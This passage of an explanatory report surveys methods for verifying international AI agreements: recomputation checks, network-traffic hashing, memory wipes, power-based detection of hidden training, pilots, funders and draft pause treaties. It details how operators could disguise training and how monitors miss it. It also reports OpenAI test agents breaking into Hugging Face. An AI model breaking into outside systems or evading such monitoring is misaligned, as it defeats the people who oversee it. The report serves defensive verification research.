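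The method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR therefore goes through the recorded answer one token at a time. A model gives each possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the verifier start from the same seed, a number that determines the noise, both add the same noise. The verifier calculates for each token *i*

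*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

where *ℓ* is the model's score, *g* is the noise and *T*, the temperature, sets how much the noise matters. It then subtracts the total for the recorded token from the highest total. If both sides chose the same token, the gap is zero. If the totals are 14.20 and 14.18, the gap of 0.02 looks like rounding, while a gap of 3 would suggest that a different model wrote the answer. One token proves little, so the verifier averages the gaps over many.

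The verifier can process a recorded answer all at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it word by word. At that speed, rechecking 1% of a cluster's answers would take about 0.2–0.3% of the computing power used to produce them all.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 2,000 prompts and ran each model in nine set-ups, collecting about a million tokens from each set-up. Some set-ups were honest but used different chips or software. Others broke the declaration, for instance by storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run.

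More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished the 4-bit model from honest set-ups with a score above 0.999 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The results were weaker when the verifier had to accept answers from different kinds of chip. For the largest model, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in temperature or a fault that affected 1% of tokens. Either matching the verifier's hardware to the operator's or combining the scores differently solved this. One honest software package differed from the rest about as much as a set-up with compressed working memory, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline. Parties to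 a treaty would similarly have to agree on how much variation counts as honest.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It detected the 4-bit model from two tokens. The operator has to record the fingerprints, which took up less than one byte per token in the easier cases. The fingerprints show that the declared model could have processed the text, but not that it generated it.

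A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would make recomputation unnecessary. But one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

DiFR has limits that matter more for a treaty than for the commercial services it was mainly tested on. The verifier needs the model's weights, so rivals would have to run it in a neutral facility. The tests didn't cover training or speculative decoding, a common technique for speeding up answers. Above all, DiFR checks only the work an operator declares, so the verifier also needs evidence that the operator did no other work.

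### Hashing at the speed of a data centre

A complete log of traffic is part of that evidence. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes the company's tests of hashing on a link that carries 400 gigabits (about 50 gigabytes) a second. At that speed, the link carries 595 million packets a second if they are all the smallest size.

The fingerprints must be long enough that two packets don't share one by chance. With *N* possible fingerprints, the first accidental match comes after √(π*N*/2) packets on average. At 595 million packets a second, that takes about nine seconds with 64-bit fingerprints and more than 1,200 years with 128-bit ones.

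They must also resist deliberate matches. Amodo shows how a few extra characters can give an order to transfer 1,000 to Alice the same simple checksum as an order to transfer 9,000. Stronger algorithms prevent this but need more computation. On a 32-core server, Amodo compared how well they kept up with incoming traffic:

| Packet size | AES-128-GMAC and SipHash | BLAKE3 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | Too slow | Too slow |
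| 512 bytes | Too slow | Too slow |
| 1,500 bytes | Kept up | Too slow |
| 4,096 bytes | Kept up | Too slow |
| 9,000 bytes | Kept up | Kept up |

AI data centres often use large packets, so Amodo considers the result good enough for realistic traffic. But an operator could try to overload the tap by sending small packets. The measurements are also the builder's own, and the two faster methods rely on a secret key that the operator must not learn.

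Amodo also tried an Nvidia network processor that would take up less room, but it reached only about 162 gigabits a second because data had to pass through its memory twice. The working version needs roughly one server, two rack units high, per link. Data centres already use links that carry 800 gigabits a second, and links twice as fast began to arrive in 2026.

The operator must also store the original data until the verifier has chosen its sample, and a fully loaded 400-gigabit link carries about 4,300 terabytes a day. Text answers take up far less space, which is a reason to put taps at the edge of a cluster rather than between its chips.

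### Filling the memory

A tap can't detect a forbidden model already inside the cluster, so the verifier could have the operator periodically erase everything and reload only declared software. To prove the erasure, the operator fills the cluster's memory with data that the verifier can predict but the operator can't compress. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. A machine that can answer all these requests has no room left for anything else.

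An operator might cheat by keeping the forbidden model and calculating each value only when the verifier asks for it. The protocol therefore builds the values in a long chain of dependent hashes and sets a time limit too short to recreate a missing value. Amodo's server could compute 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in the millisecond allowed. Recreating a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes, so the answer would come too late.

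Another computer might also help the operator. Most earlier protocols of this type assumed that the machine had no outside help. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) proved that three new protocols work even with an outside helper, as long as communication with it is relatively slow. Amodo built on this work.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports erasing a disk attached to a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of memory. Amodo then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200s and used them to estimate that erasing the working memory of one tray of newer GB200s would take 43 minutes. Including the disks raises the estimate to about 24 hours, because disks slow down during long writes. Amodo's 1-terabyte test disk took about 1 hour 35 minutes to fill, and a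 GB200 system can have 15 terabytes of disk storage.

If operators wiped their machines once a week, a 43-minute wipe would take up 0.4% of their chips' time and a 24-hour wipe 14%. Amodo expects that less than a gigabyte would escape erasure. A gigabyte could hold a model with about 500 million weights at two bytes each, but not a leading model. The estimates come only from Amodo, which corrected its first version because that version omitted part of a security requirement. Operators must wipe all the machines at the same time, or they could move a model from one to another.

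### Recognizing training from power use

Power measurements can show whether chips are doing work that the operator hasn't declared, without revealing the data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), by Rahman and Tajdari, used sensors that AI chips already have. Its data covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, plus 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to AI. Later papers report an average accuracy of about 98% across twenty kinds of disguise, but only 43% for the hardest. An operator could also falsify these readings, since its own software collects them.

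Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 open models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. It scored 0.955 out of 1 on a measure that gives the three classes equal weight. Training stands out because the chip's power use drops briefly when it updates the model's weights and has to wait for its memory.

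Another 680 recordings covered four attempts to disguise training as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates into ordinary inference, only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

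All these detectors learn from examples of forbidden work, and a state might invent a disguise that none of the examples resemble. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a preprint dated 24 November, Kimpson (2026) instead presents software that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. It raises an alarm when it flags three out of five consecutive windows.

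Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours. In a day of tests, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the model had only 168 million weights, and nobody adjusted the methods of hiding training to evade this detector.

The reference recordings are the weak point. If they leave out a permitted kind of work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so the verifier notices the mistake. But if the operator slips training into them, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. The verifier can test the monitor by running known training work, but Kimpson found a case that this test doesn't expose.

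A probe on every chip would be hard to install and guard. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead examined what a single meter on a whole site's power supply could detect. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with the same rhythm. Their software tracks this rhythm as it drifts, and a meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough to pick it up.

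In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises defeated it, by making the training schedule very irregular, which hid up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs, with one false alarm per 1,000 runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. With that much extra compute, a 100-day run would take 193 to 367 days on the same chips.

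The evidence for the meter is weaker than for the probes because Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real site. They wrote their own model of how inference draws power. They scaled the simulation to a single AI chip with a peak of 850 watts, arguing that only the relative size of the signal matters. The method looks for a regular rhythm, so other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger a false detection, and training without such a rhythm might go undetected.

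### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

Two companies have begun to test these parts together or in more realistic buildings. Amodo Design is building a pilot recomputation system that combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of H200s. It also hosted the H200s for the experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson, so their results don't show how well the method works on other equipment.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a test site with racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, according to Amodo. This pilot may be the more informative of the two, because builders have little reason to advertise their failures. Amodo's article gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either pilot.

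Lucid Computing also offers researchers free use of a site in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish their findings. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* describes one cabinet there and lists AI chips as under consideration but "not guaranteed". Even without the chips, the site can be useful for testing cables, meters and locks.

Much of the engineering has hardly begun. Amodo graded the tasks needed for the verification part of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan by a forecasting group for delaying superintelligence. The developer of *Fides*, an open-source testbed, reports that Amodo found four of 17 tasks active, six not started, seven not on track, and one, memory wipes, uncertain. These figures add up to 18, so either one is wrong or a task was counted twice. The tasks not started include software that gives reproducible answers, and those not on track include security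 for the recomputation servers.

*Fides* runs on simulated data. In its demonstration, spot checks have about a 46% chance of catching one hidden training step in a single period, and a more than 99.7% chance over ten periods. These figures don't show how real chips or a determined state would behave.

### From one rack to a national fleet

If a rack holds 32 chips, the 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier examples would fill about 900 racks. The AI Futures Project's plan would put all new and existing AI chips in data centres that the United States and China both audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Those data centres would need more than 600,000 racks to hold the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

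The number of false alarms grows with the number of chips monitored. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a site with 29,000 monitored chips would produce about 79,000 a day, though the rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once. They would still need a tested rule for combining the alarms, and an operator might try to evade it by training on a few chips at a time.

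Site-level meters would be easier to manage. At one false alarm per 1,000 day-long observations, 1,000 sites would produce about one false alarm a day. Site-level metering looks like the most practical method for a whole country, but it has so far worked only in simulation. The power measurements on real hardware come from methods that need access to every chip.

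## The organizations and funders behind the research

Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on this technology. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), he counts fewer than a dozen projects, fewer than three of which have more than five full-time staff. He thinks total spending so far on technical verification for international agreements is less than £15 million, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. Milton was asking the British government for support and admits to "talking our own book", but someone in his position should know roughly who else is in the field.

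### From Oxford to the think tanks

Oxford philosophers and political scientists did much of the early work. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Dafoe's group became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI left the university in 2021, and FHI closed in 2024. By then Dafoe had moved to DeepMind and Brundage to OpenAI, and in 2023 both worked with Ho on the paper that classified possible institutions. Trager, the first author of the 2023 certification scheme, now helps lead the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which again gives the university a centre for this work.

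The Institute for Law and AI, then called the Legal Priorities Project, published Maas and Villalobos's review of proposed institutions. Many of the researchers who wrote such proposals had training in law or international relations, which probably helps explain why the 2023 proposals described agencies in detail but covered inspections only briefly.

CNAS and RAND took up chip features in January 2024, mainly because of American export controls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, also worked on chips. MIRI spent years on the theory of making advanced AI safe before forming the Technical Governance Team, where Scher and Thiergart wrote their catalogue. Its website also hosts *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for equipment that could go into existing data centres. Companies such as Amodo and Lucid Computing then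 began building the parts.

### The same names

The report by Harack and colleagues had 27 authors, ten of them affiliated with the Oxford initiative. The others included Scher of MIRI, Janet Egan of CNAS, Onni Aarne of IAPS, and Brundage, who was by then at a new institute for evaluating AI. Aarne had also co-written the FlexHEG proposal and the estimate of how many servers would be needed to check chips' locations. Being an author didn't imply agreement with every claim in the report, so the list shows only who was in contact.

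Brundage also co-wrote the RAND design published the same month. Its lead author was Mauricio Baker, who had written the 2023 study of nuclear treaties. The two July 2025 designs are therefore less independent than they look, so agreement between them counts for somewhat less.

The engineers are just as closely connected. Naci Cankaya was at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, when he attended a two-day workshop in Berkeley with about 40 people. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, initiated the workshop. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* lists among the participants James Petrie of FLI, first author of the FlexHEG proposal; Gabriel Kulp, first author of RAND's 2024 report; and two people from TamperSec, which makes protective enclosures. The Oxford initiative later listed a paper on network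 taps by Cankaya and colleagues among its publications. A co-founder of Lucid also mentors researchers at MATS.

A group this small can agree quickly. Most people at the workshop accepted the same outline for a first system, much like the one Amodo is now piloting. But if everyone has read the same papers, they may also miss the same problems, and there are few outsiders to notice them.

Organizations outside the group have taken up its ideas. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification and discusses hardware-enabled mechanisms, using that term. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has organized a *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* whose topics include how a developer might deceive a verification system.

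### Arms-control specialists join

The Oxford report had two authors from established arms-control institutions: Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. In January 2025, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2025), a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University, announced a working group on AI governance led by Sophia Hatz. The group was still seeking funding.

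On 13 and 14 April 2026, nineteen teams used the centre's data on past agreements to study AI governance, according to its *Events & Outreach* page. The roughly 60 participants included graduate students, early-career researchers and arms-control professionals.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how strictly they check compliance. START I scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. Agreements on the most dangerous weapons averaged only 14 points more than those on less dangerous ones. The team thinks politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other, while agreements among many states usually had weaker checks.

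The scores depend on weights the team chose, and two days is a short time to test an explanation. Still, the result fits what Coe and Vaynman would expect, and it gives reason to doubt that fear of a technology alone will produce strict inspections. The team expects rules for advanced AI to include reporting duties more easily than deep access to systems and training data.

The working group's members include researchers from AI governance organizations, according to the centre's *International AI Governance* page. Schwab published *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, which presents her results from the April event, on the forum of effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety.

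### Almost nobody in mainland China

The Oxford report lists no affiliations in mainland China. Participants at the Berkeley workshop discussed when and how to include Chinese researchers, and concluded that a Chinese research community working on AI treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent", although one concerned with AI safety was emerging. This was the impression of a mostly Western group, and Chinese military or government laboratories could be studying the subject without publishing.

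Senior Chinese scientists have signed statements calling for verification research, but this falls far short of testing equipment such as network taps. Each side would have to trust the equipment. If only Western engineers have tried to break a device, Chinese officials have no reason to accept that it is secure, and their own engineers might need a year or two to assess it. Each side could build its own devices for use outside the chip, but China would still need people who know how to build them.

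Funding rules may have contributed a little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grants from wealthy donors, could fund companies and individuals only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, though charities elsewhere could apply. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, accepted applicants from every country.

### What the funders asked for

In the second half of 2024, SFF opened the first large funding call for FlexHEG chips, which would check compliance themselves. Its *Application Announcement* (2024) asked for "compelling prototypes within 12 months", with applications due by 6 October. SFF hoped the chips would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. It was willing to pay extra for speed, and by default it required grantees to publish their designs.

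*SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists the results. The donors expected to give $4.1 million, of which $2.7 million came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, $1 million from FLI and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson. Amodo received the largest recommendation for a single project, $1,229,000. Two projects at Earendil were to get a combined $1,342,000, and TamperSec was to get $461,000. Those three companies account for about 74% of the total, and universities for most of the rest.

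Longview then issued its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, planning to award between $2 million and $10 million. It wanted mechanisms that would work on leading Nvidia chips within one to five years, preferably through new firmware or added equipment. These included location checks accurate to 100–500 km, limits on how fast anyone could copy out a model's weights, sensors to tell training from inference, and sealed enclosures for chips already in use. Longview also offered to pay teams to attack these mechanisms.

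Longview acknowledged that a rival state that doesn't mind being caught could probably defeat such hardware, and that an ordinary company doesn't need it. It saw the best targets as those in between, who would cheat only if they thought nobody would notice. Shavit had made the same assumption in 2023.

| Funder | Purpose | Amount | Date the funder gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | FlexHEG prototypes and research | $4.1 million expected | 2024 |
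| Longview Philanthropy | Hardware-enabled mechanisms | $2–10 million planned | Closed; no year given |
| Open Philanthropy | Oxford AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 | None |
| Open Philanthropy | GovAI, general support | $2,995,207 | February 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy | Zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits | $615,000 | None |

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the table's second-largest donor if Longview's upper estimate is used. But its grants to Oxford and GovAI support whole institutes, and verification is only part of their work. It also gave $240,597 to an initiative on AI chip export controls at the Institute for Security and Technology. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, with a deadline of 25 January 2026, covered AI governance in general.

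Britain has put public money into related subjects. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has £59 million for *Safeguarded AI*, which aims to use AI to prove that critical computer systems are secure, and nearly £50 million for *Scaling Trust*, which is about AI agents that deal with one another. The two sums total roughly seven times Milton's upper estimate of funding for all treaty verification so far. Nora Ammann, a director of *Safeguarded AI* and a co-author of the FlexHEG proposal, argued in a personal capacity for hardware checks in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (2025).

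The AI Security Institute would be an obvious place for the work, but in August 2026 Milton was still urging it to start a verification team, award small grants and test Amodo's pilot by trying to disguise training as inference. Lucid has found more support elsewhere in Europe, where a government-funded research institute hosts its test site.

### Did the money turn research towards hardware?

SFF cited the CNAS and RAND reports and the FlexHEG proposal as the basis for its funding call, so it was paying people to build something that researchers had already proposed.

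Donors also support the organizations that produce the proposals. Open Philanthropy gave money to both CNAS and RAND before they published their reports on chips. General grants help determine which organizations have staff free to write reports, though they don't dictate the subject.

The funding calls had a clearer effect on later research. Universities and think tanks can produce a design on paper with ordinary salaries, but a rack of H200s and a team of engineers require a sponsor. Without SFF's grants or similar funding, there might have been far fewer prototypes by 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* also set out its top research priorities, which applicants had good reason to follow.

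Even so, grantees didn't simply build what SFF described in its first call, which was chips that enforce rules on their owners. Amodo, which received the largest single grant, now works mostly on taps, power measurements and memory wipes, which can all be used with existing chips. Its grant was for general support, so it was free to change direction. The funding seems to have affected how fast the hardware arrived more than which hardware was built.

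### A few donors with a purpose

Tallinn provided about two-thirds of SFF's round and 89% of Amodo's share. He also co-founded FLI, the second-largest donor. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. If two or three of these people lost interest, much of the field could close within a year or so.

Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic, and staff of leading developers have helped write important papers. It is hard to say which way these ties would push the research, because an agreement that froze the current order would suit the leaders, while one that stopped large training runs would hurt them badly. A more practical danger is that companies steer engineers towards claims that are convenient to prove. Milton wants the AI Security Institute to ask developers which verification projects they want finished.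 That makes sense as a way to get access to equipment, but a suspicious government might choose quite different projects.

SFF said in its call that working prototypes would help by "bolstering the belief" that AI governance is feasible. A funder that wants a particular answer may get it, because researchers who find that something can't work have less to show for their grant. SFF did offer to pay for work that challenged its assumptions, but its published list of grants mostly gives "general support" as the purpose, so an outsider can't tell how much went to critics.

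There is nothing wrong with engineers working towards a goal as long as someone competent tries to break the result and can publish what happens. There is little record of such testing in AI verification. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo rates such attacks among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid's own site, which has an independent red team, is meant to help, but the first set-up has only 16 chips, and Lucid says this set-up is not good enough for a treaty.

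### The comparison with Project Vela

Amodo Design presents Project Vela as a model. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the project in 1959 to find ways to detect nuclear tests underground, in the atmosphere and in space. Vela funded seismology as well as satellites, which could monitor for Soviet tests without Soviet permission.

As a sponsor, the American government had capabilities that no donor can buy. It could set off explosions to see what its instruments recorded, and compare the results with secret intelligence. Governments could do something similar for AI. Milton points out that only people with a state's experience of hacking can properly test equipment meant to resist hacking by a state. He also notes that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance while keeping its secrets. Britain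 didn't need a treaty partner for this, and a government with a few data centres could do the same now.

State funding would bring in people who expect to rely on the findings, though it would not make the research neutral, since Vela also served a government with a policy to pursue. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union went further with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. AI verification has had no equivalent, and private donors can't arrange one without two willing governments.

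## 2026: proposals to slow AI and the US-China talks

Calls to slow AI development grew much louder in mid-2026, including some from the companies building it. On 4 June, Anthropic warned that within two years AI systems might design and train their own successors with little human help. It called on the leading laboratories to slow or pause work on their most advanced models. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

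In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. Several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

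On 28 July, the letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally.

Some proposals to pace AI stop well short of a pause. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models and building applications. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a blunter option, a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally.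 It claims the US government could impose this ban with essentially no preparation.

Both are plans for one country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) sets out the usual objection to such plans, that a government restraining its own companies may hand the lead to a foreign programme. A mutual pause answers this objection only if each side can detect a secret project early enough to act. Two designs, one from before the summer's events and one from after, are meant to make that possible.

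### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI drafted the articles of a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body.

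The main rules apply to the size of a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports it in advance and shows inspectors the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
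| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The last rule exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so governments can't stop people from using them but could try to prevent large improvements to them.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them, remotely if necessary. Each state would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

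The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At optimistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small group of unmonitored chips could do little that the treaty forbids. Monitors would also follow new chips through factories, from memory and processors to finished servers. If they couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

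Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips are doing. The draft lets them use cameras, power and network measurements, features built into the chips, and recomputation of declared work. They could also slow the connections between chips. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. With this fallback, the treaty could take effect before the prototypes mature, but a lot of expensive hardware could be left idle.

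Hidden chips are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Yet 100 hidden chips, each running at the 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second used in earlier examples, would reach the banned level in about 290 days, so the search can't reliably enforce the limit.

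They answer that governments can search at home with powers no foreign inspector has. They can make owners report their chips, read distributors' sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. This works against a company hiding chips from its government, but not when the government itself is hiding them. For that case, the draft relies on national intelligence and on challenge inspections, which a party can request at a suspect site. The Executive Council approves these inspections and generally acts by consensus, so either power could hold up an inspection of its own sites.

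### Banning research

The draft also forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea". They include it because the compute needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year, and one invention can cause a much larger drop. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the requirement about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. An approach that needed few AI chips could make chip monitoring useless.

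Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises the same objection to export controls, that better algorithms can partly replace chips. A research ban would address this objection if governments could enforce it.

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could supply further evidence. Approved training runs could use only methods on a whitelist. An unfamiliar technique in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

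That would catch a laboratory that used its discovery in a declared training run. A researcher working on paper or with a few chips leaves much less evidence. An innocent researcher can't easily prove that she isn't doing banned work, and a government could use the list of people being monitored for other purposes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which develops methods for this part of an agreement, acknowledges that others could misuse them and that evaders could use the paper as a guide. The research ban looks like the hardest part of the draft to verify, but the training limits won't stay useful for decades without it.

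The draft provides for diplomatic pressure and sanctions against violators, followed if necessary by other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. Those other steps resemble MAIM, except that the parties would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation. States outside the treaty couldn't buy AI chips or the machines used to make them. Enforcement would be hardest against the United States or China, because every other member would depend on the coalition they lead.

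Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up the American lead, risks exposing secrets during inspections and could help authoritarian governments. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but they saw no political will for it.

### The hardwired pause

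In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, and in an English version in Mint, summarized it for newspaper readers. They would restrict the hardware and let people go on using existing models:

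1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. They make inference-only chips instead, which run approved models quickly but can't practically train new ones.
3. Governments register the training-capable chips already in use, and inspectors check that nobody is training frontier models on them.
4. As inference-only chips become available, owners retire the old stock.

The authors think such a pause could last a decade or more. Internationally governed "scientific preserves" could set aside some training-capable chips for declared research that others can examine.

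Chip production looks like the easiest part to verify. The most advanced chips require lithography machines from ASML, each of which takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Fithian, a statistician, told Nautilus that China had come closest to building the whole supply chain at home but still needed foreign components.

The pause would require a census of existing chips. Fithian argues that chips leave long paper trails, partly because a company that doesn't report its purchases loses valuable tax deductions. That is a good reason to expect honest records from companies, but not from a state hiding chips for its own project, since the state also controls the tax office. Eichengreen and colleagues list an incomplete census among the things that could undermine the pause.

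During the transition, inspectors would also have to check what the old chips are doing. Fithian acknowledges that the tools for this are "still being developed", so he relies on a violation being too large to hide easily. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and an evader would have to pretend for all that time that its chips were doing something else.

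At the speed used in earlier examples, 100,000 chips working for five months perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 500 times MIRI's limit. Much of the difference in optimism comes from this gap. The hardwired pause is meant to stop models more capable than today's best, so inspectors can miss small training runs without defeating that purpose. MIRI set its limit far lower because it doesn't know which models will prove dangerous and wants a margin for better algorithms.

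### Can an inference-only chip stay that way?

AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a product that gives some idea of what such a chip might look like. In its HC1 chip, the start-up Taalas permanently etched the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the circuits. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts, but nobody had published an independent test. The model has only 8 billion weights, so the HC1 doesn't show that the method would work for a frontier model.

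A chip like this is of little use for training a different model, because its weights can't change. But it has some ordinary memory, which can hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Its owner could train an adapter on another machine and load it onto the chip, so the parties would have to decide how large an adapter to allow.

A chip with fixed weights also becomes obsolete as soon as its owner wants a better model. A pause would remove much of that drawback, since new frontier models would stop appearing. It could also protect the companies behind the approved models from competition, and Eichengreen and colleagues think governments would have to regulate those companies.

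Other inference-only chips might run any approved model, which would make them more useful but their restrictions harder to trust. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that a determined state might train on existing inference chips, so inspectors would need to examine the design and confirm that the finished chips matched it.

Reinforcement learning poses a further difficulty because much of it is inference. If inference chips could load new versions of a model, a cheater could use them to produce the model's attempts at each task and update the weights on a smaller hidden cluster. For example, if updates took a fifth of the computing, the cheater would have to hide only that fifth. A chip with permanent weights would help the cheater much less, because it would keep producing attempts from the original model.

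### The clock on a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* examines Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a verified pause, in which the United States and China stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Both countries would open their data centres to audits and make their research transparent. The difficulty is that both would keep adding computing power during the pause.

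Suppose a pause freezes frontier AI models, and a secret project using a fixed share of a country's chips would need 18 months to overtake them. If the country's computing power doubles each year, a project using the same share would need nine months if it started a year into the pause, and four and a half if it started after two years. If the other side needs six months to notice and respond, the pause is safe at first but not after two years, even though nobody has cheated and neither side's models have improved.

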